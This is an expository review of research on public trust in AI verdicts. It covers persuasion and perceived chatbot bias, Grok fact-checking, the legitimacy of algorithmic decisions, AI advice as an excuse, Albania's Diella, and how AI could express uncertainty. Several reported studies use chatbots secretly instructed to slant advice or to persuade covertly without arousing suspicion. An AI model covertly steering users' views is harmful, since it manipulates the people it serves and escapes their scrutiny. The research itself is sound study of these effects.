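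In three experiments on AI verdicts about moral wrongdoing, *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions* found that people's reactions depended partly on whether a verdict fitted their existing moral and political values, whatever they thought of AI in general. People who welcome an AI's judgment may therefore do so because it agrees with them rather than because they think it is neutral.

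## Political questions and belief in the machine's neutrality

People who welcome an AI's verdict because it agrees with them may never have considered whether the AI is neutral. Researchers can test whether believing an AI is neutral makes it more persuasive by giving everyone a chatbot with the same instructions and varying what people believe about its bias. Politics suits this kind of experiment because a short message can make a chatbot seem to favor the other side.

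### A chatbot from the other party

In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) ran such an experiment with 2,144 Americans. Each held at least one of six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves, that rent control improves affordable housing, or that every job an immigrant takes means one less for a citizen. Of the people the researchers first surveyed, 93% held at least one of these beliefs.

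Each person discussed one of their beliefs with ChatGPT over three rounds. The researchers instructed the model, GPT-4.1, to persuade the person of the economists' view without making up evidence. One group saw no message before the conversation. A second read a general caution saying that no system can be perfectly neutral but that AI companies work to reduce bias. A third read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party's views and that its answers might too.

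The fourth group read a similar warning that included facts about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from the opposing party. DiGiuseppe and Robison told Republicans that Altman had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden. They told Democrats that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. They used only true statements and real photographs, so an honest critic could make the same company look aligned with either party.

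The table shows how far agreement with the mistaken belief fell, on a scale from 0 to 4.

| Message before the conversation | Average fall in agreement | Persuasion lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | – |
| General caution | 1.17 | 2% (not significant) |
| Warning of bias against the person's party | 0.93 | 23% |
| Stronger warning, with facts about Altman | 0.86 | 28% |

The stronger warning also made people less likely to give up the mistaken belief entirely. Among those who had agreed strongly with it, 22.1% gave it up after reading the stronger warning, compared with 34.4% of those who saw no message.

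Chatbots therefore seem to be persuasive partly because people believe they aren't opponents, but it's hard to say how much this belief matters. Most of the persuasive effect remained when people were warned, which suggests that it came mainly from the arguments. But some people may not have believed the warning, and about a fifth couldn't correctly recall what the message had said about bias.

The 28% could also be too low because no group answered the question twice without a conversation in between. The researchers had picked people who agreed at least moderately with the belief, and some of them would probably have given a milder answer the second time anyway. If that explained 0.2 points of the fall in every group, the chatbot's own effect would have been 1.00 points without a warning and 0.66 with the stronger warning, or 34% less.

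The warning changed the conversations too. DiGiuseppe and Robison had another AI model compare pairs of transcripts and pick the person who argued more. People who had read the stronger warning wrote more and argued back more, but they weren't clearly more dismissive. Since the chatbot was replying to different messages, the groups didn't see exactly the same arguments. The warning may have made people trust the chatbot less or prompted them to think of objections they wouldn't otherwise have raised.

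People who argued back may not have been weighing the evidence fairly, even though arguing back looks like the opposite of deference. The researchers think party loyalty motivated people to look for objections. If so, they weren't just defending their party's policies, because the warnings also worked on people whose mistaken belief went against their party's position.

Republicans who saw no warning were already more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against them. The warnings increased this suspicion in both parties, and the resulting drop in ChatGPT's persuasiveness did not differ significantly between them.

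On all six topics, the chatbot could defend a mainstream view among economists. Some of the statements included value judgments, such as the claim that the government should balance its budget as a household does, but none was as contested as whether abortion should be legal. A chatbot's apparent political leaning might matter more on questions without an expert consensus, though this experiment can't show that.

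### Why an AI label changes so little

If people thought of machines as neutral and found neutrality persuasive, a message should become more persuasive when they learn that an AI wrote it. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,601 Americans. Each read a message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote all the messages, but the researchers told some participants that the author was an expert AI model, told others that it was a human policy expert, and didn't tell the rest who the author was.

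The messages raised support an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale, and the labels made no significant difference. Support rose 0.11 points more with the AI label than with no label, and 1.04 points less than with the human label. Of the people who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it. The study could have missed a small effect, and older people responded less well to the AI label than to the human one.

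Some studies have found that people rate messages lower when they think an AI wrote them. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as AI-written. But Gallegos and colleagues point out that people's ratings of a political message don't reliably show how much it changes their views. For example, the participants who rated a philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT changed their views about as much after advice from either.

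The results of the two experiments are compatible because readers can't tell from "an AI wrote this" whose side the author is on. The human expert in the comparison had no stated party either, so readers had little reason to suspect one author more than the other. DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings gave readers a reason to suspect ChatGPT. The general caution in that experiment supports this explanation, since it cast some doubt on ChatGPT's neutrality without naming a side and barely reduced persuasion.

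The experiments also differed in other ways. Gallegos and colleagues ran theirs in July 2024, chose policies that hadn't become partisan, and showed people a single message rather than a conversation. Neither experiment included a human adviser from the other party, who might have lost as much influence as the chatbot. The results therefore don't show that machines benefit specially from seeming neutral. A chatbot may simply start without the party label that many human sources have.

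AI labels do matter when something's value depends on its source. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labels on AI-made images reduced belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. Unlike an argument for paying student athletes, which is equally good whoever wrote it, an image of a flooded street is evidence of a flood only if a camera took it.

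### Slant that users don't notice

People often have no warning that a chatbot favours one side. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, asked 299 Democrats and Republicans to imagine they were a mayor dividing money between education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. Each person proposed a budget, discussed it with a chatbot and then revised it. The chatbots were all versions of GPT-3.5, and the researchers had secretly instructed some of them to take a liberal or conservative position.

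Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal one cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0. The slanted chatbots used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one but stressed different concerns. For example, the conservative chatbot talked about keeping citizens safe, while the liberal one talked about a more equitable society. Someone who hears only about safety may not realise that the chatbot is favouring some priorities over others.

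Of the people who used a slanted chatbot, 54% recognised that it was biased, but the researchers found no sign that noticing the bias protected them from it. The comparison is weak because it involved only about 100 people in each party and because noticing wasn't randomly assigned. People who saw the most heavily slanted replies may have been both more likely to notice the bias and more likely to change their budgets, which could hide a real benefit from noticing. In a few comparisons, people who said they knew more about AI than most were less affected by the slant, but this evidence has similar weaknesses.

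Writing assistants can influence people without appearing to give advice. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that suggested text favouring one side, and both their posts and their answers to a later survey shifted towards that side.

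*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026) reports two more experiments, with 2,582 people in total. Biased autocomplete suggestions moved users' attitudes towards the AI's position, and moved them further than the same suggestions presented as ordinary text. According to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, most people who saw the biased suggestions called the assistant reasonable and balanced.

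Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, made no difference. "Nothing helped," the researcher Mor Naaman told Scientific American. Warnings about ChatGPT's politics had a different result, perhaps because people can argue with a chatbot in conversation. A person who accepts an autocomplete tool's ending to a sentence has written at least part of the argument, and may come to see it as their own.

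A hidden slant may have much less effect outside experiments like these. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a field experiment in which 3,160 people used a chatbot for four weeks so that they would get used to it and trust it. For the next eight weeks, some of them used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. Their attitudes shifted by 0.034 standard deviations. At the end, other participants had a single, openly persuasive conversation on the same topic, which shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations.

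The difference may arise because a chatbot can seldom bring up basic income naturally in people's conversations, while a direct request for help with a political decision gives it a much better opportunity. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that small effects in short experiments add up over months of use.

### Asking Grok who is right

People also ask chatbots to judge disputes in public. On the social media site X, anyone can tag Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, beneath a post and ask whether the post is true. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted about 1.67 million English-language fact-check requests to Grok and a rival, Perplexity, between February and September 2025.

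People do not only ask Grok about facts. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, used an AI model to sort 169,137 exchanges from the spring of 2025. In 17.8%, people wanted Grok to verify something. Another 12.5% fell into a category the researchers called debate, which included questions such as "Who is right?" Grok's replies had a median of 44 views, and about three-quarters of users in the sample had asked only once. Grok was new to the site at the time, so habits may have changed since.

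Grok's verdicts on questions of fact match those of professionals only moderately well. Renault and colleagues first reported that it agreed with human fact-checkers on 54.5% of a sample of 100 posts, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, cite updated figures of 57.9% for Grok and 59.3% for the humans, based on 188 posts. Grok therefore came close to the human rate, but that rate is itself low. Trained fact-checkers disagreed about roughly four posts in ten, so many of those posts probably don't have a simple verdict. When Grok and Perplexity both rated a post, one called it true and the other false 13.6% of the time.

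Users often have little to check Grok's verdict against. Wack and Warren collected 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026. Only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link, while 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches and the rest offered no evidence. Among posts that Grok called either true or false, it called 51.4% true, so it wasn't simply siding with the person who doubted the post. Some users weren't in doubt. An AI model classified about a quarter of the requests as rhetorical or as containing no question, and in spot-checks the researchers found people tagging Grok to mock the person who wrote the post. These users may have wanted Grok's verdict only to use in an argument.

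In an earlier experiment, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) found that AI fact-checks could make people worse at telling true headlines from false ones (*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*). Renault and colleagues found that the checks made the beliefs of 1,592 Americans more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. But Democrats and Republicans responded differently when told that a check came from Grok, though not when told it came from Perplexity. On X, people who ask Grok for fact-checks are also more likely to be Republicans, while those who ask Perplexity are more likely to be Democrats. People may not associate AI in general with a political side, but they can associate one with a chatbot whose owner is famous.

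X already had a system, Community Notes, that relies on agreement between people instead of trust in one source. Volunteers write notes to correct or add context to posts, and a note appears only if contributors who have tended to rate notes differently agree that it is helpful. This is close to the idea of neutrality as approval from both sides, but it is slow. Bobek and colleagues found that the first helpful note took a median of 21 hours to appear, while Grok answered within three minutes of a request.

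Indicator's *Grok, is this true?* describes a working paper that compared Community Notes activity after Grok's launch with a projection from the previous three months. People requested, wrote and rated fewer notes than projected. Other changes on the site could explain some of the drop, but if Grok did cause it, users have been getting quick answers from a machine whose owner takes sides in politics instead of waiting for opponents to agree on a note.

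### Warnings that protect mistakes

If belief in a machine's neutrality makes people easier to persuade, warning them about bias seems an obvious remedy. The best evidence for such warnings comes from *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026). In two experiments, 3,208 Americans discussed housing policy or another political issue with a chatbot that tried to change their view. Some first read a short warning that people can prompt chatbots to persuade or manipulate, and that chatbots may emphasise one side of an issue.

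The warnings reduced the change in attitudes by 48%, though this was only about 2 points on a 100-point scale. They did not significantly reduce trust in AI generally. In the second experiment, also telling some people which way the chatbot would argue gave no detectable extra protection.

DiGiuseppe and Robison's general caution, which also named no side, had almost no effect. Its wording may explain why it had less effect than Orchinik and Rand's warning. The caution said companies were trying to make chatbots less biased, while the warning said chatbots could have motives beyond providing accurate information. People may be more willing to accept a chatbot they consider imperfect than one they suspect of having an agenda.

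Neither kind of warning helps people distinguish a sound argument from a slanted one. Orchinik and Rand's chatbots argued against whatever most participants believed, so resisting them was reasonable. DiGiuseppe and Robison's chatbot was instructed to be truthful and tried to correct mistakes. The warnings in that study left more people believing that tax cuts pay for themselves or that immigrants take jobs from citizens. Orchinik and Rand recognise the problem and call for research on making people more discerning rather than more sceptical of everything.

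A warning could have the same drawback outside politics. Suppose a cousin tells the brother, truthfully, that the chatbot's maker sells advertising to a chain of care homes. He would have good reason to distrust the chatbot when it recommends a home for his mother. But he might also dismiss its point that she could fall and lie on the floor until morning, which is true whoever pays for the advertising.

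## Whether people accept decisions more when a machine makes them

People can ignore advice, but a decision affects them whether they agree with it or not. Suppose the siblings settle on a care home that has one free room and eleven applicants, and a program ranks their mother fourth. The family may be upset and still think the home was entitled to choose this way. Researchers use the term "perceived legitimacy" for the belief that a decision-maker has the right to decide and that people should accept its decisions.

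People can like an outcome without thinking it legitimate. A family that got the room by bribing the manager would be delighted but would know the manager had no right to give it to them. People can also be wrong about who has the right to decide. The sociologist Max Weber studied legitimacy as a belief among people who obey. Surveys can measure whether people accept a decision-maker, but not whether they should. If the program secretly favoured applicants who could pay full fees, the other families might accept its ranking only because they didn't know.

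### Why people accept losing

In *Procedural Justice* (1975), the psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker compared ways of running a trial. People, including those who lost, thought a trial was fairer when the two sides, rather than the judge, controlled the presentation of evidence. Thibaut and Walker thought people wanted this control because it made a fair result more likely.

A later experiment suggested that people also value being heard for its own sake. Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley (1990) gave students a work target. Some students could give their opinion before the target was set, some only afterwards, when it could no longer affect the target, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke too late still thought it fairer than those who never spoke did.

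Tom Tyler studied real encounters with the police and courts in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), interviewing 1,575 people in Chicago and 804 of them again a year later. Their views of the authorities depended more on whether they thought the procedure was fair than on whether they got what they wanted. Tyler emphasises four things that make a procedure seem fair: a chance to speak, neutrality, respectful treatment and an authority with good motives. People who are happy with a result may remember the procedure more favourably, but the laboratory experiments, which assigned procedures at random, support the same conclusion.

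The program that ranks the care home's applicants might seem neutral, since it has no data on which family plays golf with the manager. It also has no obvious motive to cheat, which helped the AI in the experiments on enforcing labour standards. But a family may find no place on its form to describe the afternoon their mother spent on the kitchen floor, and a ranking can't show her much respect. So whether people accept the program's decision more than a manager's should depend on which of these things they care about most.

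### Managers, judges and algorithms

*Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions* (Lee, 2018) tested how people react to four kinds of managers' decisions about workers. Participants read that either an algorithm or a human manager had made the decision. They considered the two about equally fair and trustworthy for assigning work and setting schedules. They considered the algorithm less fair and less trustworthy for hiring and evaluating workers, and felt worse about its decisions. Many thought it lacked the intuition to judge a person, and some found it demeaning for a machine to evaluate people.

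Even where the ratings were equal, participants gave different reasons. They thought the manager's decisions were fair because the manager had authority, and the algorithm's because it was efficient and objective. Perceived neutrality therefore seems to have partly taken the place of the authority that usually makes a manager's decisions seem fair.

*When eliminating bias isn't fair*, by David Newman, Nathanael Fast and Derek Harmon (2020), reports four laboratory experiments with 798 people and a field experiment with 1,654 people in an organisation. Participants thought personnel decisions were less fair when an algorithm made them than when a person made identical ones. They assumed that the algorithm had reduced people to numbers and left out context and qualities that are hard to measure, so they thought its decisions were based on less accurate information.

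Their suspicion may be right about many hiring programs, but a manager who skims a file for two minutes may use less context than a program does. Participants seem to have assumed that a human would look at the whole person, though the experiment didn't require the human to show this.

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia asked people to judge the fairness of legal proceedings with a human or an AI judge. People thought the proceedings with a human judge were fairer, but the gap shrank when the AI judge held a hearing and gave a decision that people could understand. They saw an AI judge that did both as about as fair as a human judge who did neither.

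Less predictably, doubts about whether the AI would consider the case thoroughly and reach an accurate result explained more of the gap than doubts about whether it gave the parties enough chance to speak or understood their point of view. Lack of voice therefore did not seem to be the main objection to the AI. A hearing may make a judge seem more thorough as well as more willing to listen.

In some studies, people often rated decisions by machines at least as highly as decisions by humans. Frank Marcinkowski and colleagues (2020) surveyed 304 students at a German university, who thought an algorithm would make fairer admissions decisions than a human committee. German universities already select students for many courses largely by school grades, so the students may not have felt that much would be lost by using an algorithm. *In AI we trust?* (2020), by Theo Araujo and colleagues, reports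 how a Dutch national sample of 958 people responded to scenarios from health, justice and the media. Participants worried about the risks of automated decisions in general, but often rated a specific decision by an AI at least as highly as one by a human expert.

This difference between general and specific questions matters for law. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues, 2026) cites German and Dutch surveys in which people considered AI in the legal system particularly risky and gave it low approval. In a German survey on 71 uses of AI, people rated deciding legal cases as risky and of little benefit to society. Such ratings don't show whether people fear, for example, a wrongful conviction, a biased judgment or a judge without empathy.

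Kieslich and colleagues asked a representative sample of 488 Germans to name the risks and benefits of two uses of AI themselves and to explain how they would weigh those risks and benefits. One use was a chatbot that gives legal advice, and the other was an AI that replaces a human judge in settling a dispute and proposes a solution. People named a wide range of risks and benefits and made complicated trade-offs between them. For example, someone might fear that AI would make judgments more biased but still welcome it because it would make legal help cheaper.

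Most experiments compare the machine with a human who is free and available, so they don't account for people who lack that option. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer, for example, may have to choose between an AI and no help at all, and may accept the AI's settlement only because she has no alternative.

### Mistakes and human supervisors

In *Governing algorithmic decisions*, Ari Waldman and Kirsten Martin (2022) gave participants short descriptions of public decisions that differed in their importance, the data used, the errors that resulted, and whether a person or an algorithm decided. Participants thought automated decisions were less legitimate when more was at stake. Human supervision of the algorithm made its decisions seem more legitimate, especially important ones in areas such as parole, policing and healthcare.

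Supervision made participants more willing to accept a system even when its decisions were still likely to contain significant errors. Supervision is a good reason to accept a system if the supervisor catches mistakes, but in practice supervisors may catch few. The students in the flight simulator had accurate gauges in front of them and still followed most of the aid's wrong instructions.

Mistakes also reduced the perceived legitimacy of human decision-makers more than that of algorithms. This may not contradict algorithm aversion, because participants in the aversion experiments were choosing whose forecasts to bet on, while Waldman and Martin's were judging whether a decision-maker had a right to decide. People may refuse to bet on a faulty program and still blame it less than a careless official. The algorithms may also have started with less legitimacy to lose.

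### When the outcome is unequal

Suppose the care home's program gives fewer rooms to women than to men with the same needs. The women would lose the same rooms if a sexist manager made these choices, but other people might react differently.

In eight studies, including one with technology workers, Yochanan Bigman and colleagues (2023) compared how people react to sex discrimination in hiring by an algorithm and by a person. Participants were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated, and less likely to hold the company responsible or legally liable. This was mainly because they saw less prejudice behind the algorithm's decisions. Companies also got less credit for reducing inequality when an algorithm had done it.

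Part of this reaction is reasonable. A manager who rejects women because he despises them is acting from contempt, which a program can't do. But the company chose the program and could have tested it, so it may still be to blame even if no manager was sexist. Under employment law in America and Europe, an employer can be liable for a rule that puts one group at an unjustified disadvantage, even if nobody intended it.

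Andrea Bonezzi and Massimiliano Ostinelli (2021) found in *Can algorithms legitimize discrimination?* that people were less likely to see racial or gender disparities as biased when they came from an algorithm. People believed that an algorithm ignores who they are and applies the same rules to everyone. Members of the groups that lost out believed this too.

Applying the same rule to everyone can still produce unequal results, as the dispute over COMPAS showed. Someone who assumes the procedure is unbiased needs another explanation for the inequality, and may easily turn to a stereotype. For example, they may conclude that a hiring program selects few women because women are worse at the job. Bonezzi and Ostinelli found that people became more likely to endorse such stereotypes and less willing to act against the disparity.

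Newman's participants also believed that algorithms ignore individual context, but they thought this made decisions less fair. The findings may differ because people had different situations in mind. A worker imagining her own evaluation wants someone to notice that she covered for a sick colleague, while an observer comparing how many men and women a company hired may be glad that nobody looked beyond the rules. The people a machine judges could therefore become less willing to accept its decisions, even while its use reassures everyone else.

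### AI advice as an excuse

Using a machine may also protect people from blame. The family might blame the care home's manager less for turning the mother away if he tells them the computer recommended it.

Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, tested this with real money. They first had 60 people choose between keeping 100 points (worth £4) and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a scheme that offsets carbon emissions. Before choosing, some had read advice from GPT-4 or another person to take either the selfish or the generous option. The rest had no advice.

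A separate, representative sample of 633 Americans then decided how much to punish the decision-makers. Each evaluator had 70 points and could spend up to 20 on punishing a decision-maker, who lost three points for each one spent. Evaluators knew what had been recommended and whether by an AI or a human, but didn't read the advice itself. The table shows the average number of points they spent punishing a selfish choice.

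| Advice before the selfish choice | Points spent on punishment |
|---|---|
| None | 5.41 |
| AI recommended the selfish option | 4.33 |
| Human recommended the selfish option | 4.35 |
| AI recommended the generous option | 6.03 |
| Human recommended the generous option | 6.21 |

Selfish advice cut the punishment by about a fifth. The AI's advice was as good an excuse as the human's, and the study was precise enough to rule out a difference of more than about a third of a point. The researchers had expected a human's advice to be a better excuse, since people see humans as more responsible for what they recommend.

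Evaluators thought selfish decision-makers were more responsible for their choice after AI advice than after human advice, but didn't punish them more. Evaluators may have been lenient partly to reward obedience, because they also punished generous decision-makers who had ignored advice to be selfish slightly more than other generous decision-makers.

Each evaluator judged all ten combinations of advice and behaviour. Seeing AI and human advice one after the other may have led them to treat the two alike, whereas a family that hears one excuse from one manager has no such comparison. The stakes were also small, and the harm fell on a carbon scheme rather than a family member.

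Leib and colleagues describe a study in which experienced managers who wanted to share responsibility preferred advice from humans to advice from algorithms. Given the results of the punishment experiment, these managers may have underestimated how well AI advice would work as an excuse.

Handing over the whole decision could be more tempting than asking for advice. In experiments by Köbis and others, cited in the same paper, people cheated more for money when an AI acted for them than when they acted themselves. They cheated most when, instead of writing explicit rules, they could choose the AI's training data or give it a vague goal such as maximising profit, which doesn't require telling it to lie.

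### A minister that can't take bribes

Albania has made the most public attempt to win acceptance for decisions by having a machine make them. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI called Diella to his cabinet. Reuters' *Albania appoints AI bot as minister to tackle corruption* (2025) reported that Diella would manage and award all government contracts with private companies and would be immune to bribes and threats. Rama offered the machine's lack of motives as a reason to trust the state, promising that "public tenders will be 100 per cent free of corruption" (CP24, 2025).

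Diella had launched as a chatbot in January 2025, and its duties in the new job were unclear. AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* notes that the government hadn't published details of how the software would work. Fortune (2025) reported that Diella addressed parliament on September 18 as an animated woman in traditional dress and said it was "not here to replace people, but to help them". Opposition members banged on their desks and shouted, and the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes.

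Thirty-nine lawmakers from the opposition Democratic Party then asked the Constitutional Court to strike out the relevant parts of two presidential decrees, according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026). They argued that the government had created a new ministerial structure and given it powers with no basis in the constitution or existing law. The court refused their request by a majority on October 8, 2026.

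That sounds like an endorsement of government by AI, but the court's reasoning was close to the opposite. Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) reproduces the decision, which holds that a technological tool can't create, extend, transfer or replace public powers. The court then found that it couldn't hear the challenge on any of three grounds:

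- It can review general rules, but the decrees affected only the prime minister.
- It can settle disputes over powers between branches of the state, but the lawmakers weren't a party to such a dispute.
- It can examine whether an official is eligible for office, but Diella isn't an official.

The court published its full reasons on November 9. Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) reports that the court described Diella as a program for processing data in public tenders, with no legal capacity and no rights. Diella is therefore not a minister in law, so the constitutional rules on who may be one don't apply to it, and the government kept it. Two dissenting judges would have struck the provisions down.

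Meanwhile, prosecutors were investigating the agency that built it. In December 2025, Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025) reported measures against eight people, including the director and deputy director of the National Agency for the Information Society. By August 2026, both faced charges of breaking procurement rules and cooperating with a criminal organisation, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), which relays an investigation by a network of journalists. Prosecutors allege that officials rigged tenders in return for kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. Nobody had been indicted by then, and Diella's development wasn't among the suspect tenders.

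The government has also scaled down its promise. When Rama presented a new procurement model in 2026, he said his government was ready to start building the electronic system in which Diella will work. According to *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, a government page from the Media and Information Agency, Diella is to oversee stages such as writing technical specifications and evaluating bids, but humans will still make the decisions. The economy minister aims to introduce AI into procurement in the autumn of the following year, the agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj* reports. On this evidence, Diella has not taken over the job Rama announced.

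Even a finished system that nobody could bribe would have to apply criteria that somebody chose. Suppose two companies bid to build a school. On a scale of 100, the first scores 90 for price and 60 for quality, and the second scores 60 for price and 85 for quality. If w is the weight on price,

total score = w × price score + (1 − w) × quality score

With equal weights, the first company wins by 75 to 72.5. If price counts for 40%, the second wins by 75 to 72. The winner changes when the weight on price is about 45%. An official who knew the bids in advance could pick the winner by choosing the weight, and the program would still calculate the scores correctly. Even an honest official would have to choose a weight, and informed people can disagree about how much a better school is worth.

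### When acceptance should worry us

Public acceptance is valuable because courts and councils can't argue with every person who loses, and a town where people ignored every decision they disliked would be hard to live in. But acceptance can come from features that don't improve a decision. The students who gave their opinion after the target was final felt better treated, even though their opinion could no longer change it. In a 2005 review, the psychologist Robert MacCoun called procedural fairness a double-edged sword because an authority can use the appearance of a fair hearing to keep people content with bad outcomes.

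Chatbots make such appearances easy to create. The care home could add one to its application form that asks about the mother's falls and thanks the family for explaining, while the program still ranks applicants using the same few boxes on the form. The family would probably find this process fairer, although it would be fairer only if what they typed could change her place on the list.

Rejection is an equally poor guide to whether a decision is right. People in Newman's experiments thought identical decisions were less fair when they came from an algorithm, so a care home could lose applicants' trust by replacing a biased manager with a more accurate program. If the home brought back the manager to please applicants, some families would be wrongly denied rooms.

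The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005) that people's acceptance of a power doesn't justify it if they accept it only because that power produced their acceptance. Williams was writing about coercive states, but a weaker version of his test applies to machines. Acceptance should count for little when it depends on a belief about the machine that the people in charge have encouraged, even though they know it is false or haven't checked it. A government asks for this kind of acceptance when it advertises an AI minister as incorruptible before publishing how the system works.

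The belief that the program has no favourites is more worrying when it also discourages scrutiny. Few families who believe this will ask what the program counts, let alone use whatever right of appeal they have. The home's manager might then receive no complaints and sincerely take this as a sign that the system is fair. One way to test the families' acceptance would be to tell the family that came fourth that ability to pay made up a third of the score, and then ask whether they still accept the ranking.

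## How an AI system can signal uncertainty on value-laden questions

A chatbot's answer to a contested question may depend on uncertain facts, on a debatable choice of values, or on both. Users can judge the answer better if they know which, just as a family whose mother came fourth in a care home's ranking can judge the ranking better once they know what it counts. Adding "this is a complex issue" doesn't help much, since it doesn't tell users whether the uncertainty is about facts, values, or both.

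If a resident asks a chatbot whether the city council should go ahead with a proposed ban on private cars in the centre, the chatbot may need to convey doubt about the facts, doubt about how much each value should count, and the fact that people disagree.

A probability or a range suits uncertainty about facts, because people can check it later. For example, an AI system might estimate that the ban would prevent about 40 hospital admissions a year, with a plausible range of 20 to 60, and add 300,000 hours a year to people's journeys (these numbers are invented). If the council introduces the ban, researchers can compare the estimates with what happens.

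Even exact numbers wouldn't settle whether the ban is worth it. No later measurement could show that someone who was 70% confident in a moral view should have been 50% confident, though some philosophers do assign such probabilities. A chatbot can more usefully show how the answer depends on the amount of travel a resident would accept to prevent one admission. At the best estimate, the ban adds 7,500 hours of travel for each admission it prevents (300,000 divided by 40), and the plausible range is 5,000 to 15,000 hours. Whichever estimate is right, a resident who would accept 20,000 hours should support the ban, and one who would accept only 2,000 should oppose it. Better data could change the answer only for residents whose limit falls within that range.

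The cost-benefit calculation leaves out noise, trade and the pleasure of a quiet street. Some people also find it dehumanising when an AI applies cost-benefit analysis to moral problems, a complaint that Stray and colleagues found in their study of balanced approval.

Disagreement is different from doubt, since a resident can be certain the ban is right while half the city opposes it. She learns very little if an AI system tells her only that opinions differ, and would learn more from hearing who holds which view and why. A shopkeeper who expects to lose customers is making a prediction, which could be wrong. A driver who accepts all the health figures but thinks the council shouldn't decide how people travel disagrees about values, and better figures won't change his mind.

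An answer that keeps these things apart might read:

> The air would almost certainly get cleaner. My best estimate is 40 fewer hospital admissions a year, though it could be anywhere from 20 to 60. Journeys would take about 300,000 hours longer in total, or 7,500 hours for each admission prevented at my best estimate. I can't predict the effect on shops with any confidence. Whether the ban is worth it depends on how much you value health compared with time and convenience, and more data won't settle that. Many who live in the centre want clean air and less noise. Some disabled residents fear losing the only transport that works for them. Some drivers accept the health figures but think the council shouldn't decide how they travel.

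*On OpenAI's Model Spec* (2024), a LessWrong post, recommends separating factual claims from value judgments in this way. It describes vague both-sidesism as a common habit of human institutions that don't want to look biased. But the separation can't remove every value judgment from the factual part, because somebody still chose to count hospital admissions and hours. Another writer might have started with the effect on taxi drivers' incomes.

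### Expressing doubt about facts

A source is well calibrated if the claims it makes with 80% confidence prove correct about 80% of the time. To measure this, researchers usually sort claims into groups by confidence and average the errors:

calibration error = sum over all groups of (group's share of the claims) × |average confidence − share correct|

Suppose a chatbot makes 50 traffic predictions with 90% confidence and gets 35 right, then makes another 50 with 60% confidence and gets 30 right. Its confidence is 20 percentage points too high in the first group and matches its accuracy in the second, so its average calibration error is 10 points. Nobody can calculate this for the chatbot's opinions on car bans, because that would require knowing what share of them is correct.

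Even on factual questions, people often can't tell from a chatbot's answer how likely it is to be right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people answers to multiple-choice and trivia questions, with explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. The answers came from three models that have since been replaced. The researchers compared people's estimates with the models' internal confidence, the probability that a model assigned to its own answer, which users don't normally see.

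When a right answer was compared with a wrong one, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time, while people's confidence was higher for it only 59% or 60% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%. On the multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated the models' accuracy.

In the experiment, longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. A chatbot needs more words to explain the disagreement over the car ban fairly than to give a verdict, and the extra length might make the whole answer seem more reliable. However, the experiment tested only questions with known answers.

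In a second experiment, the explanations opened with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". When the researchers looked only at cases where the phrase happened to match the model's internal confidence, people judged more accurately how likely the model was to be right and were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Their own answers didn't become more accurate, probably because they knew too little about the subjects to correct the model. A resident who learns that a chatbot is unsure how to weigh health against convenience is in a better position than those participants, because she can consult her own priorities.

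Chatbots don't reliably choose the right hedge by themselves. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites earlier findings that expressions such as "I think" and "probably" often don't match a model's internal confidence.

### "I'm not sure" and "it's not clear"

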